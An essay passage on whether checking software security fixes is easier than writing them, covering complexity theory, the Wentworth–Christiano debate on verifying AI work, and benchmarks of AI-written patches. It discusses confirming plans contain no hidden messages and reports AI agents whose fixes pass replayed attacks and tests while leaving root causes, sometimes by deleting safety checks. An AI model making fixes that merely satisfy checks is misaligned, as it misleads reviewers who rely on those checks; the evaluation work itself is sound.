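The reviewer already has a fix f and needs to decide only the second half of the statement, whether OK(f, x) holds for every x. If inputs have a limited length and each run has a time limit, a single failing input is a short certificate for a "no" answer, and anyone can confirm it by running the program. If that input is an attack, it is a bypass. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates form a class called co-NP.

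A "yes" is much harder to certify. A program might read a filled-in Sudoku grid and print the passwords only if the grid solves a particular puzzle. Any solution to the puzzle is an exploit, so proving the program safe means ruling out every way of filling the grid. A clever argument may do this quickly for some puzzles. But if every unsolvable puzzle, on a grid of any size, had a short proof that it was unsolvable, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

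Alignment researcher John Wentworth's forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* started a long discussion of such cases. One commenter described the task of confirming that a plan contains no hidden message as "more co-NPish than NP-ish". Even when a plan contains no hidden message, having the whole plan does not make that easy to confirm.

Finding a fix lies one level higher than checking one. The question "Is there a complete fix of at most ten lines?" contains both halves of the statement and belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and co-NP. Even with a magic box that instantly gave the right verdict on any fix, a patcher would still have to search for a fix to put into it. The theory therefore supports a version of the slogan, but this is of little use to a reviewer because checking is already infeasible in the worst case.

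These classes describe how hard the worst cases get as programs and inputs grow. A particular fix may still be easy to find and check, and engineers routinely solve very large instances of problems that are hard in theory. If P turned out to equal NP, the reviewer's question and the patcher's would both be in P too. The proof might still have no practical use because, as Axios points out, it need not contain a method that is fast enough.

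### Ten candidate fixes

A small calculation shows why "easier than writing" doesn't mean "easy". Suppose a program has 65,536 possible inputs (16 bits) and a patcher has ten candidate fixes. Nobody involved knows anything about the flaw, so they can only apply the test to one input after another. Call each application of the test a run.

| Task | 16-bit input | 64-byte input |
|---|---|---|
| Check one fix completely | 65,536 runs | 2^512 runs |
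| Search all ten fixes | up to 655,360 runs | up to 10 × 2^512 runs |
| Confirm a bypass that someone supplies | 1 run | 1 run |

The search may end sooner, because the patcher can drop a candidate at the first input it fails and stop at the first candidate that passes on every input.

In both columns, checking one fix takes a tenth of the work of searching all ten. At a million runs a second, the reviewer of the 16-bit program finishes in less than a tenth of a second. The reviewer of the 64-byte program needs about 4 × 10^140 years, so checking is infeasible even though the patcher's search would take ten times longer. Sixty-four bytes is only about the length of a file path with a couple of folders in it.

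The factor of ten also assumes that the patcher tests every candidate on every input, which means doing the reviewer's entire job at least once before submitting a fix. A careless patcher can submit the first candidate on the list without running it. Checking is then harder than writing, because the reviewer needs 65,536 runs and the patcher used none. Whether the reviewer has the easier job therefore depends on how much checking the patcher has already done, which the reviewer can't tell by looking at the fix.

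People who review real software reason about inputs in groups instead of trying 2^512 of them. A good reviewer of plexus-utils can divide all possible file names into those that resolve to a path inside the target folder, those that resolve to the folder itself, and those that resolve to anywhere else. The reviewer then needs only three short arguments instead of an impossible number of runs. But the division has to be right, and the 2016 check wrongly grouped "/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f" with the files inside the target folder.

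Choosing the groups takes expertise. Someone who knows path traversal knows which differences between file names matter to the file system. Without that knowledge, a person has to try inputs, which works when they are 16 bits long but becomes impractical long before they reach 64 bytes. Extra computing power can therefore replace missing knowledge only when the set of inputs is small or someone has already worked out which small part of it to search.

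### Programs without limits

Many programs have no fixed limit on their input. A server may run for months, and an attack on it may be a sequence of requests, each harmless alone. Attacks on use-after-free flaws often work this way. There are 2^1536 possible sequences of just three 64-byte requests, and an attacker can send more than three.

Without limits on input and running time, the question "is this fix safe on every input?" is undecidable, which means that no single method can answer it correctly for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to any question about what a program does, rather than how its code looks, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

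For any program Q, we can build a server that runs Q first and, if Q ever stops, sends the passwords to whoever asks. This server is dangerous if and only if Q stops. A method that could always distinguish safe servers from dangerous ones could therefore determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

This does not make checking software for security hopeless. Alfonseca and colleagues drew that kind of conclusion about AI, arguing that nobody could contain a superintelligent system because nobody could compute whether it would do harm. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, traces the core of their argument to Rice. The response points out that if that argument worked, people would also have to give up on formal verification, the established field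 of proving that programs behave correctly, and they don't have to.

Rice's theorem is about a single method that must work for all programs, but a reviewer has only one program to judge and can insist on a kind that is easy to judge. A reference text on *Rice's theorem* gives statically typed languages as an example of such a restriction. In these languages, the programmer declares what kind of value each variable holds, and a checker inspects the source code before the program runs and rejects anything that breaks the typing rules. The checker never has to predict what the program will do, but it also rejects some programs that would have run without trouble.

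Websites make the same trade. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* observed that most sites do not let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler notation instead. The maintainer of the file server could similarly refuse every fix that edits file names by hand and accept only fixes that call one well-tested function for locating files. Each review would then take less expertise, but someone with expertise would have to choose the function and write the rule.

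Reviewing also becomes easier if the patcher states why the fix works. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato distinguish finding true statements about a program from checking statements that someone else has supplied, and they formalize the popular belief that finding them is harder. A patcher might supply the statement "every file this code opens lies inside the target folder", perhaps with a proof that a simple program can check.

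### Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth denies that complexity theory supports the general claim that checking is easier than solving. NP is by definition made up of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so anyone who takes their examples from NP has already selected for easy checking. Checking is easier than solving for those problems, but Wentworth considers this a much less impressive claim. His counterexample is the halting problem, which Turing studied. It is trivial to write a program that stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it stops.

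A commenter offered a less extreme example with prime numbers. Multiplying 101 by 103 gives 10,403 in one step. Someone given only 10,403 has to find its factors to confirm that it is the product of two primes, and this is very hard for numbers hundreds of digits long. Checking is easy if the writer also sends the two primes.

In a later discussion, Wentworth described a case very close to the maintainer's. A contractor sends back a large piece of C code, and the buyer wants to know whether it does what they asked and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to answer both questions, but Wentworth thinks that specifying what the buyer wants for such a tool takes at least as much work as writing the code. He also expects that a good security engineer would distrust the tool's assumptions. Another participant argued that writing can be easier than checking because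 a writer can stick to cases they understand well, but a checker has to deal with whatever they are given. For example, someone writing a patch can use a path function they have relied on for years, while a reviewer may have to check a patch that uses a home-made one.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI systems from human feedback, replied that people believe the slogan more because of everyday life than because of complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared Wentworth's example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It would be very hard to confirm that a pile of 6.0000001 inches was tall enough, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that stops can reject one that nobody can understand.

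Christiano has also argued that software is easier to check than to write if the checker can try it out and the author supplies good tests and clearly explains what they did and why.

Sending work back is good advice for security fixes, but it protects only against fixes that look doubtful. The maintainer can return a fix that is too tangled to follow and ask for one that applies a single rule about where files may be. The plexus-utils check of 2016, however, was short, clear and exactly the kind of fix a sensible maintainer would have asked for. The patcher's explanations and tests have a similar weakness, because a patcher who did not think of "....//" will leave it out of both.

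A reply to Christiano in the thread said checking is hard when there is an adversary and when the claim covers every possible input, and both are common in security. An adversary deliberately looks for borderline cases, including ones that the checker won't recognise as borderline. On this view, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. (Christiano answered that if errors in papers carried the death penalty, nobody would feel competent to write them either.) The reply also listed secure software as easier to write than to verify.

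Christiano largely conceded that last example. He agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while the defender has to watch everywhere. But he thought checking was easier again at the next step, since it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem and quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. Leike relies on the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he suggests that a second AI model could point out possible bugs for a person to confirm. In the toy calculation, searching for a flaw takes 2^512 runs, and confirming a reported one takes a single run.

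Christiano then asked for a counterexample, a vulnerability so obscure that people could not confirm it even after someone pointed it out. He had looked at entries in the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. The reply was that people would seldom notice such counterexamples if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano's answer was strong for software in particular. If nobody can follow an expert's argument that a flaw exists, the expert can still attack the system and show the result.

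Another commenter, writing after Christiano had left the discussion, asked what happens when the AI runs out of objections. The developers repair each problem the AI points out until it reports nothing more, but they still don't know that the program does what they want. This is the central difficulty for a security fix. If an attacker finds nothing, the fix might be complete or the attacker might not be good enough, so how strongly the result supports the fix depends on the attacker's skill.

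Wentworth returned to the dispute in a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He looked around his house at his keyboard, chair and refrigerator and guessed that most of them were bad in ways he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. He says he misses these flaws "because I don't know what to pay attention to", and that manufacturers have no reason to remove flaws that buyers don't notice.

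Critics in the comments answered that Wentworth had replaced the claim "checking is easier than making" with "checking is easy". A refrigerator with hidden faults refutes the slogan only if its owner could build a better one more easily than find the faults. They are right about the slogan, since hardly anyone could build a refrigerator, and the maintainer of the file server could not have written the fix. But a person who relies on a check needs it to work, however hard the alternative would have been. Wentworth replied that if people's survival depends on even one property of a system that is hard to verify, that difficulty prevents them from handing the work over. Completeness is much the same kind of property in a security fix.

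Christiano and Wentworth disagree less about software security than their slogans suggest. Both accept that it is hard to confirm that arbitrary code is secure. Christiano expects to deal with this by refusing unclear work and using AI to find the flaws, while Wentworth expects the important flaws to be ones nobody knows to look for. The record of official fixes partly supports Wentworth, because developers and reviewers who knew path traversal well missed the neighbouring folder for nine years. It also partly supports Christiano, because once somebody had found the gap, a single archive was enough to prove it.

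### Wei's conditions applied to fixes

Wei predicts from this asymmetry that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he calls this verifier's law. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. Whether security fixes meet these conditions depends heavily on whether "verify" means confirming that the known attack fails or that the fix is complete.

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is. People rarely argue about whether an attack still works, because they can run it. They do argue about where one flaw ends and the next begins, as with the three flaws in Chrome's media code, and about whether removing a feature counts as a fix. Security fixes mostly meet this condition, with disputes at the edges.
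2. A checker can verify a solution within seconds. Sending the PoC again usually takes seconds, though a large project's tests can take hours. For completeness there is no such procedure.
3. A checker can verify many solutions at once. Computers can replay attacks against thousands of fixes in parallel. Expert reviewers can't work that way, and Glasswing has already run short of them.
4. The verdict follows the quality of the solution closely. Security fixes fail this condition worst. The ten-line fix, the 2016 plexus-utils fix and a complete fix would all get the same result from a replayed PoC and a passing set of tests.
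5. A checker can rank many solutions by how good they are. A scorer with twenty different attacks can count how many each fix stops, and such a count is useful for training. It is a poor guide to safety, because an attacker who knows about the one open route has no use for the other nineteen.

Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, makes the same distinction for code in general, listing "passes a specific test" as taking little effort to verify and "fulfills a specification" as taking a lot. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about handing research to AI where people can evaluate it through experiments and formal methods. Anyone can test a security fix experimentally by attacking the fixed program, but the result is conclusive only if the attack succeeds.

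If Wei's law is right, AI patchers will improve fastest at whatever their developers can score easily. If the score comes from replaying a PoC and running a set of tests, they will improve fastest at writing plausible fixes. Reviewers would then learn less and less from these quick checks, because nearly every fix would pass them, and any routes left open would be ones the checks don't cover.

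## What running tests shows and what it misses

Quick checks are especially useful to a weaker reviewer because running them takes no knowledge of security. The maintainer of the file server can replay an attack, run the project's tests or leave a computer generating inputs overnight without having heard of path traversal. If such checks reliably distinguished complete fixes from incomplete ones, supervising a stronger patcher would mostly take computing time.

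Researchers who study AI-written fixes mainly use five checks of this kind, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it tests | What the reviewer needs besides the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the PoC | The reported attack fails | The PoC |
| Run the project's existing tests | Intended behaviour, where the tests cover it | The tests |
| Run more attacks found by fuzzing | Variants fail | A way to recognise damage automatically |
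| Compare outputs on harmless inputs | Intended behaviour more widely | A second program that handles those inputs correctly |
| Run tests written for the official fix | The program responds correctly to the reported attack | Those tests, which developers write once they have a fix |

### Replaying the attack

Replaying a PoC is quick, but obtaining one can take hours. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, looked for working PoCs for 1,000 published vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. They found public PoCs for 442 and, allowing two hours for each, got 192 to run. For the other 558, they spent up to two hours each trying to write a PoC from public information, and succeeded for 38. They first searched the tests that developers released with their official fixes, a source that doesn't exist when a new fix arrives. A maintainer doesn't have to find or write a PoC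 if the vulnerability report includes a working one.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a simple precaution of undoing the fix and replaying the PoC a third time. If the attack still fails, something other than the fix may have stopped it. All 23 AI-written fixes in the paper's trial passed, though 12 were for small exercises. The ten-line fix to the file server would also pass, and the paper says that its result does not measure general correctness.

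### The project's own tests

Running the existing tests takes more computing time than running the proof of concept (PoC) but still requires no expertise. Wei and colleagues gave 13 AI models and agents one attempt at fixing each of 230 vulnerabilities. Together, the systems produced 638 fixes that stopped the PoC. Of these, 557 also passed tests of the surrounding functions, and 81, about one in eight, failed them.

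Tests catch only what their writers thought to check. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. One function turned a name into a number and used it as a position in a list, without checking that the list was that long. OpenSC's developers added the missing check. The paper compares their fix with a wrong one that rejects every name the function can read, valid or not. This blocks any attack on the function, but also stops it from creating the file it is meant to create. The wrong fix still compiled, stopped the proof-of-concept exploit and passed all of the project's tests.

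### More attacks from a fuzzer

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. To check a fix, a reviewer can give the PoC to a fuzzer, which changes it thousands of times and keeps the versions that crash the old program. The reviewer then runs the fixed program on those versions. Most studies also use a sanitizer, an add-on that halts a program as soon as it misuses memory, so that even errors without visible symptoms count as crashes. The reviewer does not need a reference fix (a fix already known to be correct) or any understanding of the flaw. Of the five checks, fuzzing is the weakest one that tests variants of the PoC.

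The number of new attacks found depends on the kind of fuzzer. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran two kinds for ten minutes each. For a typical vulnerability, the fuzzer that followed the PoC's route through the program and branched off from it found 33 new attacks, while the one that explored the program more broadly found four.

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) fuzzed for much longer, 12 hours per flaw. They studied 178 flaws in C and C++ programs and compared fixes by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with those by their own agent, Kumushi. The agents produced 349 fixes that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests. Fuzzing broke 44 of them. Human reviewers with experience in security research then examined the other 305 and judged that 57, nearly one in five, had stopped the crash without removing the root cause.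 The reviewers did not have to show a working attack for each of the 57, so some may be safe in practice. Such a review takes about 16 minutes per fix, by an estimate the researchers cite, which is far less time than the fuzzing took, but it requires much more expertise.

Fuzzing works best when damage is easy to recognise. The file server doesn't crash when it sends out the passwords, so a fuzzer could happen to try "....//" and record a normal response. Someone first has to configure the fuzzer to report any file from outside the shared folder, and a person who can state that rule is already close to a complete fix. For memory errors, the makers of sanitizers have already written the checks, so testers don't have to. Most of the evidence on fuzzing fixes comes from memory errors in C and C++, where fuzzing is most likely to work.

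Some variants are also hard to reach by chance. In the plexus-utils case, a fuzzer could have turned the blocked file name "../escape.txt" into a working attack, "../target.txt", by changing six letters. But picking those six characters at random from an English keyboard would produce the right ones only about once in 735 billion tries. Someone who had noticed the missing slash would type them immediately. AI agents can also search deliberately, and the one Iranmanesh and colleagues built found a way past an already accepted fix in 41% of runs.

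### Comparing behaviour on harmless inputs

A reviewer who looks only for crashes would accept the OpenSC fix that rejects every name. To catch the error, the reviewer can compare the fixed program's results with those of a second program on the same harmless inputs. How much the comparison reveals depends on the second program.

Sarker and Lahiri check a fix by comparing the fixed program with the old, vulnerable one, which is always available. They consider a fix good if it changes what the program does on attacks and leaves everything else alone. They tested the idea on 134 correct fixes and 251 wrong ones, which they made by planting small errors in developers' fixes. All of the fixes stopped the PoC. Running harmless inputs and watching only for crashes or failed builds exposed 6% of the wrong fixes, while comparing the program's behaviour before and after the fix exposed 64%.

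It also flagged 18% of the correct fixes, in some cases because the developers had changed harmless behaviour on purpose. Another function in OpenSC released memory when an earlier step returned zero, and then used that memory again. The developers changed the condition so that the function released the memory only if the step returned a negative number, which signals an error. This closed the flaw, but it also made the function stop and report errors that it had previously ignored without crashing. The comparison correctly reports this difference, and a person then has to decide which behaviour is right.

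When the researchers made harmless inputs by altering the PoC mechanically, the comparison exposed only 10% of the wrong fixes. It exposed 64% when they had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and work out inputs on which the two versions might differ. This supports the premise that checking a fix takes knowledge as well as search.

The second program can also be one with the official fix, which should at least get deliberate changes right. Meta (2025) built this comparison into AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for AI-written fixes to C and C++ programs. Meta had security experts examine 44 fixes by the AI model Llama 4 Maverick that had survived ten minutes of fuzzing, and the experts accepted five. Comparison with the official fix passed those five and seven that the experts rejected. It therefore removed 32 of the 39 bad fixes without losing a good one, but seven of the 12 fixes it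 passed were wrong. The model is old by now, but the result still shows that when a weak model writes a fix, surviving fuzzing is little evidence that the fix is correct.

Even when people can compare a fix with the official one, they often can't tell whether a difference matters. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 AI-written fixes for ordinary software bugs, all of which had passed the usual tests. Automatically generated comparisons with the official fixes flagged 260 as suspicious. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and four correct, and were unsure about the other 51.

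### Tests written for the official fix

When developers repair a flaw, they often add a test to stop it coming back. The test usually contains the PoC, and it also checks that the program responds to it correctly. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example a flaw in the programming language PHP where this extra check matters.

PHP's `range()` function lists the values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 in steps of one and return ten numbers, ending with 0.9. Instead it crashed. The function has one section for ranges of letters and another for ranges of numbers, and it chose between them by adding up codes for the types of its two arguments. A decimal number has the code 5 and ordinary text has 6. Text that can also be read as a number, such as '0', gets 7. The developers had assumed that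 any total of 12 or more meant two pieces of text, but 5 + 7 is also 12. PHP therefore tried to read 9.9 as text. The developers' fix checks each code separately:

```
before:  if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)
after:   if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
```

An AI-written fix left the addition unchanged and inserted a check just before the crash that reports an error if either argument is not text. This stopped the PoC and passed PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. A reviewer who replayed the PoC would see an error message instead of a crash and probably take that for success, as the maintainer of the file server did. But the call is valid PHP, and with this fix it produces an error instead of the result described in the manual. The fix therefore fails the developers' new test, which checks that the call returns the correct ten numbers.

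Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, PVBench, from 209 such cases in 20 C and C++ projects. They tested three AI repair systems on it, each with two models and five attempts per case. The systems produced 2,952 fixes that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, but 1,250 of these (42%) failed the developers' new tests. The models date from spring 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The researchers also compared the failed fixes with the official ones and found that 680 violated the program's specification, as the PHP fix did, and 515 changed code in the wrong place. The other 55 were badly written. One of those checked for an overflow in a way that C++ allows a compiler to delete, so the finished program might not contain the check. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, every fix that passed the basic tests failed the new ones, so a reviewer choosing among several attempts would not have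 found a good one.

Passing the new tests did not prove that a fix was good either. The researchers judged that 172 of the 1,702 passing fixes bypassed a safety check instead of repairing the flaw. Some deleted the check that the PoC had triggered, and others allocated far more memory than the program needed so that an overflow would do no harm.

### PatchBench

PatchBench combines most of these checks. Shen and colleagues released it in September 2026 with 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects and used it to test 11 AI agents. Each agent received the program's code, a PoC and a sanitizer report showing where the program crashed.

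The researchers designed PatchBench to prevent two shortcuts. First, an agent might remember the official fix. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of agents' fixes were nearly the same as the developers' own. For PatchBench, the researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, and near-copies almost disappeared. An agent might also just block the crash where it happens, so the researchers chose flaws whose official fixes changed none of the functions that the sanitizer listed as running at the time of the crash.

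They then made a reference fix for each task by hand. They started from the official fix, dropped the task if that fix missed the root cause, and removed any changes that had nothing to do with the flaw. To solve a task, an agent's fix had to pass two sets of checks:

- **Security.** None of the attacks that the two fuzzers had found, nor the original PoC, may trigger the sanitizer.
- **Intended behaviour.** Harmless inputs must not trigger the sanitizer and must produce the same output as in the program with the reference fix. The fix must also pass every project test that the reference fix passes.

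| Agent | Stops the PoC | Passes security checks | Passes behaviour checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the PoC in nearly every task but solved only 59.2% of them. Counting stopped PoCs as successes inflated the agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. It also ranked the agents in the wrong order. For example, GPT-5 looks far better than Gemini 3.5 Flash by that count but solved slightly fewer tasks. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task only increased the share of tasks the best agent solved from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed on 67 of the tasks.

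The agents failed in four main ways. Most often they added a check or some extra memory near the crash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one list just before it overflowed, but the same bad values could still reach other lists. Sometimes an agent stopped every attack but left the program's output wrong. Claude Code rewrote a loop in Assimp, a library for 3D models, which changed the number of faces in the models Assimp produced. Some agents deleted the code that crashed. One agent, Buttercup, removed a block that the network analysis library nDPI uses to read details of encrypted connections. A few agents rejected valid inputs along with the attacks.

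The researchers explain the problem with a fix that Codex wrote on the older benchmark for a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. Mruby compiles a program into simpler instructions, then runs them on a component called the virtual machine. When a program calls a function with up to 14 arguments, the compiler stores each one separately. With 15 or more, it is supposed to pack them into one list. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine how to read them.

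In one unusual kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong limit and failed to pack 15 arguments into a list. The virtual machine interprets a count of 15 as a packed list, so it treated an ordinary value as the list's address and read memory it should not have. Mruby's developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list.

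The agent's fix stopped the PoC, which assigned to part of a string. A similar assignment to part of an array still caused the same bad read, because a different routine handles it and the agent hadn't changed that routine. Fuzzing could find this variant. The other fault is harder to detect because the program continues with the wrong values instead of crashing. If the first of the 15 arguments is itself an array, it passes the agent's check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as though it were the complete set of arguments. Comparing the output with the old program's would miss this too, because the old program makes the same mistake. The reviewer needs a correctly fixed program to compare against, or needs to know what the Ruby code should have produced.

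Some bad fixes passed even the full set of checks. The researchers reviewed the passing fixes of two agents by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left part of the root cause in place. These faults were in parts of the programs that none of the test inputs had reached. Atlantis comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition where manual review also found wrong fixes among those that had passed automatic checks.

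### Without a reference fix

A maintainer judging a new fix has no reference fix to compare it with. If one existed, the maintainer could install it instead of the AI's version. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that reference fixes are unavailable in normal use and suggest using the old program instead, although it is a weaker guide. Yu and colleagues say their method is mainly suited to evaluating AI systems, because it relies on a correct fix from the developers.

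Developers usually write these tests by running the patched program on the PoC and recording what it does. PHP, LLVM and several other projects have scripts that automate part of this. If the fix is wrong, the test can record the wrong behavior as correct. For example, if PHP's developers had accepted the AI-written fix to `range()` and run their script, it would have saved the error message as the correct answer.

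The case for easy checking is better than this suggests, because a fuzzer needs no reference fix to look for crashes. The PatchBench figures for Codex make it possible to estimate roughly how far a reviewer could get without one:

| Checks the reviewer runs | Fixes accepted | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PoC only | 207 | about 90 (43%) |
| PoC and fuzzed attacks | 174 | about 57 (33%) |
| The same, plus project tests and the sanitizer on harmless inputs | 144 | about 27 (19%) |
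| The same, plus comparison with the reference fix | 126 | about 9 (7%) |

A reviewer can run the checks in the first three rows without understanding the flaw, and they reduce the share of wrong fixes among those accepted from 43% to 19%. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers used their reference fixes to discard attacks on unrelated flaws and to choose which project tests counted. A reviewer without reference fixes would sometimes blame a fix for a crash caused by another bug.

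Human reviewers in Wang, Basque and colleagues' study also found that 19% of fixes were inadequate after a similar set of checks. The close match is partly luck, because the share of inadequate fixes depends on how good the patcher is. In Meta's trial, experts rejected 39 of the 44 fixes that had passed fuzzing. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the test results alone how likely a fix is to be inadequate.

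Removing most of the remaining wrong fixes takes someone who knows what the program should have done, but that person doesn't have to be a security expert. Anyone who knows PHP well can say what `range(9.9, '0')` should return without having heard of type confusion, the vulnerability class involved. A maintainer could write down the correct result for a PoC before running the fix, which would have caught the PHP mistake with almost no effort. A maintainer may therefore know more about intended behaviour than a patcher with much greater skill in security. The method works less well when a fix handles the reported input correctly but mishandles others, because the maintainer then has to think of those inputs.

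### When a good fix fails the test

Tests can also reject fixes that work. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reports an evaluation of five AI models on security fixes in which five of the security tests turned out to have rejected valid alternatives. Correcting those tests raised each model's success rate by three to seven percentage points.

A test is more likely to reject a correct fix when it specifies more about how the fix should work. Meta's comparison checks the values of variables inside the program, but Shen and colleagues object that two programs can behave identically while storing different values. PatchBench therefore compares only the final output. The researchers examined the 18 Codex fixes that had failed only this comparison and found that all 18 were wrong.

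Tests written for an official fix may be stricter than security requires, because they check for the developers' design choices as well as the flaw. In one PVBench case, Python crashes when a program deletes a required attribute from a class and then creates an object of that class with an argument. The developers' fix prevents the creation of any object whose class lacks the attribute. An AI-written fix reported an error only at the later step that used to crash. Yu and colleagues count this as a misdiagnosis, since invalid objects can still exist and might cause trouble elsewhere. A reviewer concerned only with the reported crash might reasonably accept the AI-written fix. Some of the 1,250 failures in PVBench could be like this, in which case 42% overstates the share of fixes that left users at risk.

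For a reviewer without expertise, a test that fails a good fix is less dangerous than one that passes a bad fix, because it only delays the good fix. But a maintainer who sees a failure has to decide whether the fix or the test is wrong, and running the test again won't show which.

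## Checking a fix by attacking it

A working attack is hard to find, but it leaves less room for doubt than a failed test because the maintainer can run it and see the damage.

### Variant analysis

Security researchers look for such attacks by variant analysis, the systematic search for variants of a known vulnerability. It has four steps, shown here for the file server:

1. **State the root cause.** The server opens a file without checking that the file is inside the shared folder.
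2. **Generalise it to a pattern.** The same mistake is possible wherever a name supplied by a stranger decides which file the program opens.
3. **Search for everything that matches.** This includes other ways to write "../", and other commands that open files, such as one that sends previews of pictures.
4. **Try to exploit each match.**

Microsoft (2018) described automating the third step. Once its engineers understood a flaw, they wrote queries to search the code for similar patterns, then tried to patch all the variants at once so that attackers could not exploit any that remained. Stone says that finding variants and judging whether a fix is complete both require root cause analysis. She also encourages companies to show a planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, who has already done much of that analysis.

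A use-after-free in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, shows how the first two steps work. The flaw was in the code for PDF forms. To save the state of a list box, the program first selected an option, which could run a script inside the document. The script could delete the list box, and the program would then try to read the selected items from the deleted list box. The developers' fix checks that the list box still exists before using it.

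*Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers*, by Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues, describes such a flaw with four elements: the function that contains it, the developers' assumption (the list box still exists), the call that can break that assumption, and the later use that does the damage. Each element suggests a search. Searching for the dangerous call and the later use together finds copied code, while searching for functions like the faulty one finds the code that saves check boxes. A search for the dangerous call alone finds other code that makes it, and a search for callers of the faulty function finds code further away that keeps using the list box. A first-year PhD student picked out the elements in about five minutes. The researchers' tool then scanned all of Chromium in 12 minutes, and the project found 24 new bugs.

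A search for variants of a bug finds only those that match the pattern it uses. In August 2024 a researcher reported an integer overflow in Chromium's graphics code, and the first fix was incomplete. Developers and outside researchers spent the next month looking for variants and found several, all in functions that closely resembled the original one. Four months later Zheng and colleagues' tool found another variant, in which the overflowed number passed through a chain of function calls.

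A broader pattern finds more variants but also more harmless code. In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to turn individual fixes into rules and apply them to the whole Linux kernel. One fix concerned a function that can fail when memory is short, and a program that doesn't check for the failure will crash. The kernel called this function in 197 places. The model flagged ten, and people confirmed four, three of which were the same bug as the original. Across all the rules, the researchers checked 400 of more than 22,000 findings by hand and judged 246 valid.

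The security firm Trail of Bits publishes a version of the procedure, *Variant Analysis*, as instructions for AI agents. It tells the agent to start with a pattern that matches only the known flaw, loosen one part at a time, and stop when more than about half of the matches are false alarms. This rule keeps the work manageable, but the agent may stop just before it would have found another variant. The instructions also warn against searching too literally. If the flaw involves a check called `isAuthenticated`, the agent should also look at related checks such as `isActive` and `isAdmin`, which depends on someone knowing that they are related.

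AI models can carry out the whole procedure. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. The model found nothing significant by fuzzing or by reading the code. It then read the project's history and found an old fix that added a missing bounds check to one call of a function. According to VentureBeat, a call to the same function in a different file still lacked the check. The model wrote a file that crashed GhostScript at that call, and the developers have since fixed the flaw.

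### What the patcher has already done

Variant analysis overlaps heavily with writing a complete fix:

| Step | Writing a complete fix | Checking by attack |
|---|---|---|
| State the root cause | Needed | Needed |
| Generalise it to a pattern | Needed | Needed |
| Search for matches | Needed, to know what the fix must cover | Needed |
| Exploit a match | Useful but optional | Needed |
| Change the code and keep intended behaviour | Needed | Not needed |

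The first three steps are the same in checking a fix and writing one. Zheng and colleagues say that developers already do the first two while writing a patch, so recording a search pattern takes them almost no extra work. This supports the premises that checking and writing need the same knowledge and the same search.

An attacker can stop after finding one bypass, whereas a patcher has to block all of them. But the patcher can sometimes block many bypasses without listing them. For example, if the patch checks each file's real location, the patcher only has to find every place where the program opens a file.

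A reviewer also has the finished fix to read, which can make the first step much quicker than it was for the patcher. The PhD student who took five minutes started with a bug report and a fix that showed what the developers had wrongly assumed. This shortcut is least reliable when the fix is wrong, because the reviewer may copy the patcher's misunderstanding. Even a correct fix can mislead. *The History Is the Detector* points out that developers sometimes put a check far from the dangerous operation, so a search based on the changed lines would look for the fix instead of the flaw.

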